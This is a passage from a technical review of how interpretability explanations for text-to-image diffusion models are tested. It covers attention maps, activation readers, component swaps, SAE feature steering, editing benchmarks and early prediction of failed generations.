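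We couldn't predict what happens when a word is missing from even an exact sum, because the attention weights depend on the whole prompt. If two tokens each get half the attention and each has the value 10, the output is 10 and each token has a relevance of 50%. If we remove one, the other gets all the attention and the output is still 10. Contributions can also cancel, so a token that brightens one half of the picture and darkens the other half equally would have a relevance of zero.

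The shark is also an easy case. Bernold and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 images chosen for five objects (banana, cat, goat, flamingo and penguin), so it may never have learned to draw sharks. Testing a word for an object that the network can draw but sometimes leaves out would be more informative. The images are only 64 pixels wide, and Bernold and colleagues acknowledge that their design lowers image quality.

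### Changing the highlighted word

Here is a proposed test of word-to-region maps, using one of Tang and colleagues' prompts, "strawberries and bananas beside a teapot". Researchers would generate the image, compute the map for "teapot", and generate the image again from the same noise without that word. A judge would say whether a teapot is still there, and LPIPS would measure how much changed inside and outside the highlighted region. They would then repeat the comparison with only "strawberries" removed. If the region highlighted for "teapot" changes just as much, the map hasn't identified anything specific to that word.

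Tang and colleagues' experience suggests that removing a word may change the whole picture. A narrower intervention is to block attention to "teapot" from only the highlighted positions in one run, and from the same number of positions elsewhere in another. If the map correctly identifies the positions that cause the teapot to appear, the teapot should disappear only in the first run. Replacing "teapot" with "kettle" is another way to keep the layout similar.

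To test a word's influence on the image, researchers should delete it before the text encoder runs. Replacing its vectors after encoding tests only what the generator takes from those positions, because other positions may still carry the word's meaning. Kaplan and colleagues looked for this kind of leakage between phrases by generating images from one phrase's encoded vectors alone. In 10.7% of 15,950 phrase pairs, the image contained something from the other phrase. In "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", for example, the zebra became a zebra crossing. The rate is rough, because their automatic judge agreed with people on only 81% of the leakage cases they checked.

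An intervention can also damage the image without showing that the altered part carries the concept. Li and colleagues, who traced object identity through the formatting markers in Qwen-Image, switched off 288 of its 1,440 attention heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps. The unaltered model scored 76.1 on GenEval. Switching off the heads that attend most to the prompt's words left the score at 75.5, which fits the claim that these heads do little. Switching off those that attend most to the markers lowered it to 69.6, but switching off heads at random lowered it further, to 51.3.

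Removing random heads lowered the score most, probably because random selection includes heads that keep the picture coherent. Li and colleagues found that disabling even a small share of those heads turns the image into a mosaic of unrelated patches. A lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that the removed heads carried the object. A judge should record separately whether the object disappeared from an otherwise intact picture and whether the whole picture became incoherent.

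Copying activations from another run tests a more specific prediction, that a particular new object should appear. To compare depths, Li and colleagues took the roughly 270 heads that did most to turn an apple into a banana and swapped them in groups. Swapping the 89 heads in the first ten blocks was enough to change the fruit. Swapping the 96 spread over the middle forty blocks left it almost unchanged, and swapping the 85 in the last ten changed it but distorted the picture. An ordinary attention map would not show this difference because it adds up all the layers.

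### Reading the activations with a language model

A reading test needs controls for what the reader could work out without the activations. This problem has already come up with language models, where *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained one model to answer questions about another's activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two related methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, the better method answered 64% correctly, but so did the same model when it read the original text instead of the activations. The benchmark therefore couldn't show that the method revealed anything about the other model's internal workings.

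Yamamoto and colleagues designed their test with this kind of problem in mind. Their reader, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, is the Llama model described earlier, which receives converted activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium instead of words. They trained separate readers for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, using activations from three of the 24 blocks. Each reader took about nine days to train on one processor.

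The test used 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions about details in the prompt and 3,000 about details the prompt left open. The table shows the percentage of answers at step 6 that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged correct, for the reader and three baselines. One baseline is an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model that received the generator's estimate of the finished picture.

| Who answers, and from what | Prompted details | Unprompted details |
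|---|---|---|
| Reader, no activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Reader, activations from another image | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Vision-language model, estimated picture | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Reader, correct activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

The reader uses the activations, since its score drops by 29 points on unprompted details and 33 on prompted ones when it is given the wrong activations. But more than a third of the unprompted questions can be answered from typical patterns alone. This may be partly because the filter for guessable questions was looser for unprompted details. Yamamoto and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to guess each answer from the question alone. They dropped a prompted question if the guess was right with at least medium confidence, but dropped an unprompted one only if the guess was right with high confidence.

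They also checked whether the reader had merely recovered the prompt. They gave the prompt to a language model, and gave both the prompt and the estimated picture to the vision-language model. On prompted details, both scored about 80% to 90%, far above the reader. On unprompted details, the reader beat both at every step they tested, so recovering the prompt doesn't explain its advantage there.

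### Was the image-viewing model a fair rival?

The vision-language model was comparable to the reader in size but not in training. It was a general-purpose model, and half-denoised estimates don't look like ordinary pictures. The reader had trained on questions and answers about images from the same generator, and GPT-5.6 Luna wrote both that training data and the test questions. The 23-point gap on unprompted details may therefore come from the activations, from the reader's practice with unfinished images, or from its familiarity with the questions and the generator's typical images.

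Training the vision-language model on the same questions and estimated pictures would be fairer. An even closer comparison, also a proposal, would keep the converter and the Llama model but feed them the prompt, the noisy latent and the estimated clean latent instead of the activations. Both readers would then have the same design, questions and training time. If the activation reader still did better, the hidden layers would contain information in a more readable form than the generator's input and output do.

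Such a result could show at most that details of the picture are more readable. If the generator adds no fresh noise after step 6, the prompt and the noisy latent already determine the final picture, so a powerful enough reader could in principle compute the remaining steps and answer every question. A reading test therefore measures how easily a particular reader can extract a detail, and its result depends on the reader's size and training.

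This also complicates comparisons between steps. Yamamoto and colleagues found that layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while colours, clothing and surface textures became much more readable later. That fits the way pictures sharpen during denoising. But they trained a separate reader for each step, and trained each one only once. Accuracy fell when they used a reader far from the step it was trained on.

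A reader may also miss a concept that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes this problem for language models. Researchers should therefore try an ordinary probe for door colour before concluding that the colour is undecided.

An estimate of confidence in the reader's answers would also help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence for language-model readers. When the possible answers were known in advance, scoring each of them directly was the most accurate method and best separated right answers from wrong ones. For a question about a door's colour, that would mean comparing the probabilities of "red", "blue" and the other colours instead of accepting the reader's written answer.

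### From readable to causal: attribution patching

Yamamoto and colleagues also used the reader to find the components behind an attribute, by comparing paired runs such as the red door and the blue door described earlier. Let $a$ be the reader's answer for the first image, $b$ its answer for the second, and $\ell$ the log-probability it gives an answer when it reads activations $H$. They measured how far the reader leans towards the first answer:

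$$M=\ell(a\mid H)-\ell(b\mid H)$$

The direct way to find out how much a component matters is to copy its output from one run into the other and measure the effect. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all components at once from gradients. If component $c$ outputs $w_c^a$ in the first run and $w_c^b$ in the second, its score is

$$s_c=(w_c^a-w_c^b)\cdot\bar g_c$$

where $\bar g_c$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the component's output, averaged over 32 points between the two runs.

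A made-up example shows why averaging the gradient helps. Suppose a component's output is 4 in the first run and 0 in the second, and $M$ equals the output up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger outputs. The gradient at 4 is zero, so measuring it only there would suggest that the component has no effect. The average gradient between 0 and 4 is 0.25, and multiplying it by the change in output gives $4\times0.25=1$, the true change in $M$. The score remains an estimate when many layers interact.

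Yamamoto and colleagues scored 1,375 components this way: attention heads (with their effects through text and image tokens counted separately), attention biases and MLPs. The scores predict changes in the reader's answer, but that answer could depend on something the generator never uses, so the researchers also needed to test the components on finished images.

### The component-swap test

For each of five attributes (rendering style, colour saturation, main subject, wetness and door colour), Yamamoto and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 prompt pairs. For 16 new pairs, they then generated the first image again, replacing the outputs of the top-scoring components at all 28 steps with those from the second image's run. They counted a swap as successful if GPT-5.6 Luna judged that the picture now showed the second value, and counted broken images as failures.

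Each overall rate therefore rests on 80 swaps. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, calculated here as if the swaps were independent.

| Components swapped | How they were chosen | Successes out of 80 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | activation reader | 45 | 0.562 | 0.45–0.67 |
| 4 | vision-language model | 26 | 0.325 | 0.23–0.43 |
| 4 | at random | 6 | 0.075 | 0.03–0.15 |
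| 32 | activation reader | 69 | 0.863 | 0.77–0.92 |
| 32 | vision-language model | 48 | 0.600 | 0.49–0.70 |
| 32 | at random | 10 | 0.125 | 0.07–0.22 |

This is good evidence that the reader helps find components that affect the image. Four components are only 0.3% of the total, and they were chosen without using the test pairs. However, the pairs were not typical, because Yamamoto and colleagues kept only those whose two original images looked clearly different.

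With four components, most of the reader's advantage over the vision-language model came from two attributes, rendering style and wetness, which account for 15 of its 19 extra successes. The reader's choices succeeded in 8 of 16 swaps for rendering style, against 1 for the vision-language model's, and in 10 against 2 for wetness. The methods tied at 8 for the main subject and were almost level for door colour, at 8 and 7.

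The 80 cases cover only five attributes, so testing whether the method works better for attributes in general means treating each attribute as one case. The average advantage over the vision-language model is then 24 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 51. The average advantage over random choice is 49 points, with an interval from about 32 to 66, so the evidence for that advantage is much stronger.

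The random baseline was slightly too weak, though, because Yamamoto and colleagues drew the random components only from outside the reader's top 64. They matched these components to the reader's choices by type, but a fair random draw would sometimes include components from the top 64. The restriction matters most for MLPs, since each of the 21 blocks they analysed has only one MLP on the image side, and the MLPs in early blocks scored highly for every attribute.

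The vision-language model may also have chosen components poorly for the same reason as in the reading test. For rendering style, its choices did worse than random ones at every number of components tested. A more demanding baseline would drop the reader and rank components by how much their outputs differ between the two runs. Researchers could even swap each component individually, which for 16 pairs would take 22,000 images per attribute, compared with the 500,000 that Yamamoto and colleagues generated to train the reader. This test would miss components that matter only in combination, but it would show how much the gradients add.

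### Do the components control the attribute or the whole picture?

A swap can succeed even if the components aren't specific to door colour. Copying the output of an early MLP may make the whole picture more like the second image, including its door. The judge checked the attribute and whether the picture was broken, but not whether the rest of the picture had stayed the same.

Yamamoto and colleagues addressed this by training small adapters, which they also used for steering, attached to only eight components. They compared the top eight components for the target attribute with the top eight for another attribute and with eight random ones. Across four changes, each tested on 200 images, the average success rate was 34% with the target attribute's components, 17% with the other attribute's and 8% with the random ones. The target components therefore seem to be partly specific to their attribute.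 For turning a door blue, however, the rates were 33% with the target components and 24.5% with the other attribute's, a difference that could be due to chance.

They acknowledge the limits of using one generator, one training seed and AI judges whose verdicts nobody compared with people's. The two judges in the reading test agreed on more than 90% of the reader's answers, but each saw only the question, a reference answer and the reader's answer. GPT-5.6 Luna had written the reference answers after looking at the images. If it misread an image, the second judge could not have noticed. People should therefore check the verdicts on the swaps and also check the reference answers against the images.

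We propose testing specificity more directly by swapping components between two images that differ in two ways. One prompt would be for a red door on a wet street, and the other for a blue door on a dry street. Replacing the first image's door-colour components with the second's should turn the door blue and leave the street wet. Replacing its wetness components instead should dry the street and leave the door red. If both properties change in either swap, the components control more than the attribute that the researchers assigned to them. The score would be the share of swaps in which only the intended property changes. Running the test on at least 30 attributes and a second generator would show whether the result holds beyond doors and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

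## Testing explanations by targeted editing

If a feature labelled "wood" stands for wood, adding it while a generator draws a metal table should make the table wooden and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Editing tests check such predictions. They also come close to testing usefulness, because many people want to change one thing in a picture and keep everything else.

### The procedure

Researchers generate an image, then generate it again with the same prompt, starting noise and sampling settings, but add a chosen feature's direction to the model's activations. Any difference between the two images comes from the added direction.

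Xu and colleagues add the direction only at image positions on the target object:

$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

Here $h_{t,p}$ is the activation at step $t$ and position $p$, $\hat u$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, and $M_p$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at that step, which they measured on 200 unedited images, and $\rho$ is the strength. If the typical length is 50 and $\rho$ is 0.3, the activation at each position on the object moves by 15. Scaling by $R(t)$ keeps the edit in proportion to the activations at each step. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) found that activations in FLUX.1 grow by up to about ten times during denoising, so an edit of fixed size would be large relative to the activations at the start and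 small at the end.

In generators that use classifier-free guidance, the effect of an edit can depend on which prediction it changes. These generators make one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerate the difference, so adding a feature equally to both mostly cancels out. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) added a "tiger texture" feature to both of SDXL's predictions, and no tiger texture appeared. When they added it only to the prediction with the prompt, the texture appeared at half the strength. Also subtracting it from the other prediction worked best. A researcher who only tried adding the feature to both predictions might have concluded that its label was wrong.

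Researchers should choose which feature to edit before seeing the results of any edits, using the feature's label or the image patches that activate it. A successful edit then confirms a prediction. If they instead try fifty features and keep the one that makes a table wooden, they learn only that one of the fifty has that effect. They should measure the intended change to the object separately from unintended changes elsewhere in the image, and compare methods while allowing each the same amount of change.

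### Moving features from one image to another

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark for edits made inside the generator, from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as one for a cute bunny and one for a cute pig. SDXL-Turbo generates both images from the same noise, and a segmentation model outlines each animal. The researchers then generate the bunny again while adding some of the pig's features and subtracting some of the bunny's, which produces a blend of the two animals.

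To choose the features, they compare each feature's share of the total activation inside the two outlines:

$$\gamma_i=\frac{s_i^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{pig}}}-\frac{s_i^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{bunny}}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ inside the outline. If a feature accounts for 30% of the activation on the pig and 5% on the bunny, its score is 0.25. The features with the highest scores move first.

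The prompts come from PIEBench, an older benchmark for editing images through prompts. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 pairs for each of nine types of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. They looked at every pair and kept only those where both images showed what the prompts requested and the outlines covered the right areas. This left 296 pairs, with the number per type ranging from 20 for pose to 47 for style.

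One experiment compared SAE features with individual neurons and with activation steering, which shifts the full activations in the outlined regions without splitting them into features. It varied the strength of each method and, for features and neurons, the number changed. It measured the edited image's CLIP similarity to the edit prompt and its LPIPS distance from the original image. At equal LPIPS distance, SAE features reached a higher CLIP similarity than both other methods in eight of the nine types of edit.

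Activation steering was still highly effective. The SAE features sum to nearly the full activation, so moving more features makes the two methods more similar. The SAE's advantage must therefore come from leaving some features out. This supports the claim that splitting activations into features is useful, since moving only the features that distinguish a pig from a bunny disturbs the picture less than moving everything.

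Deleting an object was the exception. The object often just moved to another part of the picture, probably because the prompt still names it and the intervention suppresses it only inside its old outline.

Checking the pairs by hand made the benchmark cleaner but narrower. In every remaining pair, the generator already makes the change when the prompt requests it. RIEBench therefore can't show whether features help when prompting fails, as it often does for a metal violin.

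The method also needs the pig image's activations before it can choose features. A user who only wants a picture of a pig already has one by then, so the method is mainly useful for blends and for keeping more of the original picture. Because the formula selects features by their activations, without anyone having to name them, a high score shows that the features carry the pig's appearance but doesn't show that a label such as "snout" is correct.

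LPIPS distance is measured over the whole image, so it penalizes intended changes as well as unintended ones. Replacing the background, for example, has to alter most of the image. Comparing methods at equal distance is still reasonable within one type of edit, but two edits can have the same distance even if one changes only what was intended and the other also changes unrelated parts of the image.

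RIEBench also gives some evidence about which parts of SDXL-Turbo do what. For colour, material, background and style edits, most of the selected features came from one late block, and for the other types of edit, most came from the block before it. How often the formula selects a block's features can differ from how strong their effects are. For example, it rarely selected features from an earlier block, although those features had strong effects when Surkov and colleagues tried them by hand.

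Other researchers have begun to use the benchmark. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it to test features whose direction can differ at each denoising step.

### Finding a feature from words alone

D-Scope, a method by Xu and colleagues, uses a text query such as "red dress", rather than a target image, to find a matching feature. For each feature, SigLIP 2 turns the 64 image patches into vectors, and D-Scope averages them into one vector $v_i$, weighting each patch by how strongly it activated the feature. SigLIP 2 also turns the query into a vector, and D-Scope selects the feature whose $v_i$ has the highest cosine similarity to it.

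With a query like "red dress", this direct search often finds a feature for dresses. A contrastive search first subtracts the vector for "dress" from the query vector. Suppose one coordinate measures "dress" and the other "red", so that "red dress" is $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ and "dress" is $(1,\ 0)$. A dress feature at $(1,\ 0)$ has a similarity of 0.8 to the query, and a red feature at $(0,\ 1)$ has 0.6, so the direct search picks the dress feature. Subtracting "dress" gives $(-0.2,\ 0.6)$, or $(-0.32,\ 0.95)$ after scaling to length one. The red feature now has a similarity of 0.95 and the dress feature −0.32.

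The researchers trained 150 SAEs, one for each combination of two one-step generators (SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt), five layers, three SAE designs and five ways of preparing the activations. Each SAE has 18,432 features. They used the 30 SAEs from the middle layer for steering, and also tried the 15 SANA-Sprint SAEs among these on the slower SANA model.

The 100 target concepts are split equally among colours, materials, textures or patterns, local appearance (such as curly hair), and state or shape (such as an open umbrella). Each concept has ten contexts, five with open prompts and five with contradicting ones.

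The contrastive search produced a larger average gain than the direct search in all 45 comparisons. On SANA-Sprint the average gain in SigLIP similarity rose from 0.0218 to 0.0306, but on Nitro it rose only from 0.0179 to 0.0199. Unwanted change outside the object fell for 14 of the 15 Nitro dictionaries but rose for all 15 on the slower SANA model. Colours and textures were fairly easy to add, while changes of state or shape were harder to make with a single direction.

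### Why near-perfect reconstruction can mean little

The Nitro dictionary mentioned earlier comes from an early layer. It reproduces 99.97% of the variance with 1.5% of its features, or about 280, counted over the last 256,000 activations before the saved version. Xu and colleagues sampled 184 features from it, and only one was active in enough images to have a full set of patches, so a search by words would have had almost no features to find.

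To see how this can happen, consider the formula for explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X-\hat X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

$X$ holds the activations and $\hat X$ their reconstructions. Xu and colleagues compute each variance over all image positions and channels together. Suppose an activation has two channels, one that is 99 or 101 equally often and another that is −1 or 1 equally often. All the information about the image lies in these small differences, but the total variance is 2,501, mostly because one channel is near 100 and the other near 0. A dictionary that always outputs 100 and 0 captures nothing about the image, yet its errors have a variance of only 1, so its explained variance is $1-1/2501$, or 99.96%.

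Xu and colleagues don't establish that this happened in their early layer, but Shabalin and colleagues found something similar in FLUX.1, where most of the variance lies in a few dozen directions. When they trained SAEs on the raw activations, more than 99% of the features were dead, yet the SAEs could still explain over 60% of the variance. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had the same variance reduced the share of dead features to under 30%.

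In every setting, the three dictionaries with the fewest searchable features steered worst, but among the others, having more features did not reliably improve steering. On Nitro, for example, a dictionary with 1,583 searchable features reached a gain of 0.0226, while one with 18,189 reached only 0.0185. Researchers therefore have to test steering directly, because neither reconstruction nor the number of active features can substitute for that test.

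### One feature against a dense direction and a new prompt

The table compares the best single feature, found by contrastive search, with the dense activation difference and with regenerating the image from a rewritten prompt. "Gain" is the rise in SigLIP similarity around the object, and "outside" is the LPIPS change beyond it. All values are multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | SANA-Sprint, gain | SANA-Sprint, outside | Nitro, gain | Nitro, outside | SANA, gain | SANA, outside |
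|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 | 36.4 | 289.6 | 39.3 | 421.1 |
| Dense difference | 38.8 | 147.4 | 29.0 | 59.5 | 34.8 | 219.2 |
| Best single feature | 33.4 | 165.6 | 22.6 | 54.3 | 30.0 | 242.0 |

On SANA-Sprint, the dense difference edits better than the best feature, which achieves 86% of its gain (33.4 versus 38.8) and changes the surroundings 12% more. However, finding the feature doesn't require generating a target image. These results are for the best of 15 dictionaries on each generator. The average dictionary reaches 79% of the dense gain on SANA-Sprint, 69% on Nitro and 82% on SANA.

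Rewriting the prompt gains more than steering the feature on all three generators, but on SANA-Sprint it changes the surroundings 2.4 times as much. Much of this difference may come from the object's outline rather than the feature, because both steering methods act only on positions inside the outline, while the new prompt affects every position. A fairer comparison would let positions on the object attend to the new prompt and all others to the old one. If this preserved the surroundings as well as steering does, the difference would be due to the outline.

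Xu and colleagues' gains are inflated because they chose the strength for each case using the same score they report. They report no steering results for random features, which would show the size of this effect. (They do include a control with mismatched features when they suppress styles, but that test belongs with concept removal.) If random directions changed the similarity by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010, the best of ten independent tries would show an average gain of about 0.015. This is more than the weakest dictionary's gain of 0.0138. The results at the ten strengths are not independent, so the real figure would be lower.

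The direct search can serve as a partial control, because it picks features from the same dictionaries and uses the same ten strengths. On SANA-Sprint, the contrastive search beats it by 0.0088 on average, so the choice of feature affects the score. On Nitro, the difference is only 0.0020. Even the larger difference could partly reflect SigLIP 2's mistakes. If SigLIP 2 scores brown objects as wooden, the search will pick a feature for brown, and the brown table will then count as a success.

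### Steering with the activation reader

Yamamoto and colleagues start from the answer they want their activation reader to give. For a pencil sketch, one of the questions is what medium the image is made in, with "Pencil" as the desired answer and "Photography" as the undesired one. They attach a small adapter to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and train it until the reader, looking at the activations from step 6, prefers the desired answer. With $\ell(a^+)$ and $\ell(a^-)$ as the reader's average log-probabilities per token for the two answers, the loss for each question is

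$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\ell(a^+)-\ell(a^-))}\big)$$

This loss term is 0.69 when the reader finds both answers equally likely, and 0.05 when the desired answer leads by 3. A second loss term keeps the reader's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to what they were before. Once the reader exists, training one adapter takes about 18 minutes.

The main comparison was with Concept Sliders, a 2024 method by Gandikota and colleagues that also trains an adapter but needs no reader. It takes two phrases, such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph", and trains the adapter to shift the generator's predictions by the difference between them. Yamamoto and colleagues also trained adapters using the vision-language model from their reading test instead of the reader.

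The experiment covered eight attributes (four drawing styles, sepia, a minimal composition, golden-hour light and rain), with 32 prompts for each. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each image had the attribute. The limit applies to the average DreamSim distance between edited and unedited images.

| Method | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
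| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| Activation reader | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

The reader's adapters do best at every limit, but their lead over Concept Sliders shrinks from 24 points to 5 as the limit loosens. If we treat each attribute as one case, the 95% interval for the lead is about 5 to 42 points at the tightest limit and about −4 to 15 at the loosest. So the reader seems to help when the picture must stay much the same, but its advantage for larger changes could be due to chance.

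Part of the lead at the tightest limit may come from the strengths that Yamamoto and colleagues tried. They tried six for the reader's adapters, the weakest at half the training strength, and four for Concept Sliders, none below the training strength. Concept Sliders scored zero on ink drawing, anime and pencil sketch because none of the strengths within the tightest limit raised the success rate, though intermediate strengths might have done better. The lead is almost as large on the other five attributes, averaging 22 points, but the coarse settings may have hurt Concept Sliders there too. For every method, Yamamoto and colleagues chose the strength using the same 32 prompts on which they report results.

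The minimal-composition attribute shows why the judge's "yes" is not enough. At the tightest limit, the vision-language model's adapter beat the reader's on this attribute, 41% to 31%. But in the example that Yamamoto and colleagues show, the vision-language model's adapter replaced the scene with a close-up of a glowing display instead of simplifying the scene.

The comparison also leaves out the easiest method, adding "as a pencil sketch" to the prompt. This might change the scene enough to break the tightest limit, but that needs measuring, since people can ask for all eight attributes in a prompt.

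Yamamoto and colleagues argue that if the reader relied on accidental patterns in the activations, training the generator to satisfy it would not change the pictures in the intended way. This is a fair argument about the reader, but it is weaker evidence of how the generator normally draws a pencil sketch. The adapter changes the attention layers in 21 of the 24 blocks, so it may produce the style through computations that the original network never uses.

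### When steering depends on the prompt

Experiments on FLUX.1 by Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a correctly labeled feature can still work only in some images. Their "anime style" feature changed images generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not from "A person". They suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related. They don't report success rates, so it isn't clear how common this is.

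Surkov and colleagues steered only the first five of seven steps, because steering all seven caused visible artifacts. Subtracting features sometimes worked but could remove only small details. They also steered FLUX.1, using an SAE trained on one layer. They added the feature to the output of that layer and every later one. Their examples look good, but an edit applied to so many layers is weak evidence about what any one of them does.

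Steering can also start in the text encoder. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion and amplified single features. A vision-language model had labelled these features by comparing images with and without steering. On 100 pairs of prompts and attributes, the steered images had a CLIP similarity of 0.216 to the original caption and 0.228 to the caption with the attribute added. Olson and colleagues take this increase as confirmation of the labels, but they don't report the same comparison for unsteered images, whose similarity might also rise with the extra word. Steering also lowered the similarity to the original caption from 0.264 to 0.216, a drop four times as large as this increase. They found Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, much harder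 to steer.

### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit shows that adding a direction is enough to produce the concept. The generator may still rely on something other than that direction when it draws the concept without the edit.

One way to test whether the generator normally uses a feature is to subtract it. If a "wood" feature carries wood in the generator, subtracting it while the generator draws "a violin" should produce a violin of some other material. Results for subtraction are less encouraging than those for addition. Deletion was the only type of edit in which SAE features lost on RIEBench, and Shabalin and colleagues could remove only small details. These failures don't refute the labels, because the prompt still named the object and other features may have carried it too. But they leave open whether the features that can add a concept are the ones the generator relies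 on.

A second check is whether the edit works at activation levels that the generator reaches by itself. Xu and colleagues tried strengths of up to 1.5, at which the added vector is 1.5 times as long as a typical activation. The generator may never reach such states by itself, so we may learn little from its behaviour there about how it normally works. We propose measuring how active the "wood" feature is when the generator makes a table wooden unprompted, then steering only to that level. An edit that works at that level supports the explanation much better than one that needs five times as much.

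A feature's label may not predict what editing the feature will do. Researchers usually name a feature by what activates it, which depends on the SAE's encoder, while an edit uses the direction in the decoder. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. Training connects the two only through reconstruction. Xu and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why their contrastive search improved the target without consistently protecting the surroundings. They also cite research on language models in which choosing features by their effects on the output, rather than by what activates them, improved steering.

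An edit can succeed with almost no explanation behind it. The dense difference is just one average subtracted from another, yet in Xu and colleagues' tests it produced larger gains than any single feature. Anyone who offers a successful edit as evidence for a particular feature should therefore show that the feature had an effect that a dense or random direction of the same length did not have.

### Would an image editor do better?

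For users, the most important alternative to compare against is an image-editing model given an instruction such as "make the table wooden". None of the three benchmarks above includes one, although all three could, since the unedited image is always available.

| Benchmark | Cases | Wanted change | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIEBench | 296 pairs, nine types of edit | CLIP similarity to the edit prompt | LPIPS, whole image |
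| Xu and colleagues | 1,000 cases, 100 concepts | SigLIP gain around the object | LPIPS outside the object |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | eight attributes, 32 prompts each | judge's yes or no | DreamSim, whole image |

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) shows how to set up the comparison. It tests a training-free method that shifts the prompt's embedding against image editors and other steering methods, including *SAEdit* (2025), which uses an SAE to control edits through individual tokens. FLUX.1-dev first generates an image from each prompt. The editors, including one based on Qwen Image Edit, then receive that image and an instruction, while the steering methods work from the prompt. For two edits, the paper also measures how closely its directions match those of *SAEdit*. If simple subtraction finds nearly the same direction,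 the SAE adds little to the edit.

Xu and colleagues' benchmark would be the best place to run this test for features inside the generator, since it separates the object from its surroundings. In the design proposed here, a current editor would receive each unedited image with an instruction, such as "make the rose bloom", which already accompanies one of the benchmark's published examples. The editor would be compared with the retrieved feature, the dense difference, a random feature and the rewritten prompt. Strengths would be chosen on half of the concepts and results reported on the other half. A judge other than SigLIP 2, checked against people, would decide whether the object had changed as requested and was otherwise the same object.

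Editors usually compress the picture and decode it again, which slightly alters every pixel and could distort the measured change outside the object. Asking the editor to change nothing would measure this effect. Pasting could also distort the measurement, because a user who has the object's outline can paste the original surroundings back over any edited image and cut that change to almost nothing. The researchers should therefore allow pasting for every method and have the judge look for visible seams. Rewritten prompts would probably often leave seams, because the object tends to move.

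The editor would probably do better than feature edits on ordinary requests such as a wooden table. It could do worse when a user wants fine control over strength, or many variants quickly. With SANA-Sprint, ten strengths of a feature take ten single-step generations, and finding the feature takes one comparison against a stored list. An editor that needs dozens of steps for each picture would be far slower. Researchers should report time per accepted image, including preparation, alongside success. Training a reader like Yamamoto and colleagues' is worthwhile only if people use it for many edits or for something an editor can't do.

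## Testing explanations by finding and repairing prompt failures

Given the prompt "a red cube left of a blue sphere", a generator may leave out the sphere, swap the two colours or put the cube on the right. Debugging such a failure involves predicting it before generation ends, diagnosing its cause, and repairing the image without causing new failures. An explanation can be tested on each of these tasks.

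Missing objects, swapped colours and wrong positions need separate scores, because a method can fix one and cause another. In examples from *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image*, several rival methods for correcting positions left out an object, such as the vase in "A vase above a fire hydrant". Two objects can also merge into one.

Tests of spatial position also need paired prompts. According to *InfSplign* (2025), generators often draw nearly the same picture for "left of" and "right of". Such a generator would get about half of a balanced set of prompts right even if the relation had no effect on its images. To catch this, researchers can run both prompts from the same starting noise and count a success only if both images are correct.

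### Predicting a failure before the image is finished

Suppose a generator succeeds in 70% of attempts and takes 28 steps per image. Retrying until one attempt succeeds takes 1/0.7 attempts on average, or 40 steps. A perfect predictor that stops every failing attempt at step 6 would lower the average to about 30.6 steps, with 28 for the successful attempt and 6 for each of the 0.43 failures expected before it.

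Real predictors let some bad attempts through and stop some good ones. Let $p$ be the generator's success rate, $r$ the share of good attempts that the predictor keeps, $s$ the share of bad attempts that it stops, $\tau$ the step at which it decides and $T$ the total number of steps. The average cost of one success is then

$$\frac{\tau+(T-\tau)\,\big[pr+(1-p)(1-s)\big]}{pr}$$

In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for a predictor of missing objects. They trained it on Stable Diffusion images labeled by an object detector. For each requested object, the predictor receives the object's attention map, the generator's current estimate of the finished picture and a CLIP vector for the object's name. At step 10 of 50, it kept 90% of good attempts and stopped 58% of bad ones. With those rates, the example above would take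 about 36 steps instead of 40. If the predictor kept fewer than about 70% of good attempts, using it would be slower than going without it.

Later decisions are more accurate but save less time. At step 25, the predictor stopped 77% of bad attempts, but the time saved in simulations was 14%, compared with 38% for a decision at step 5.

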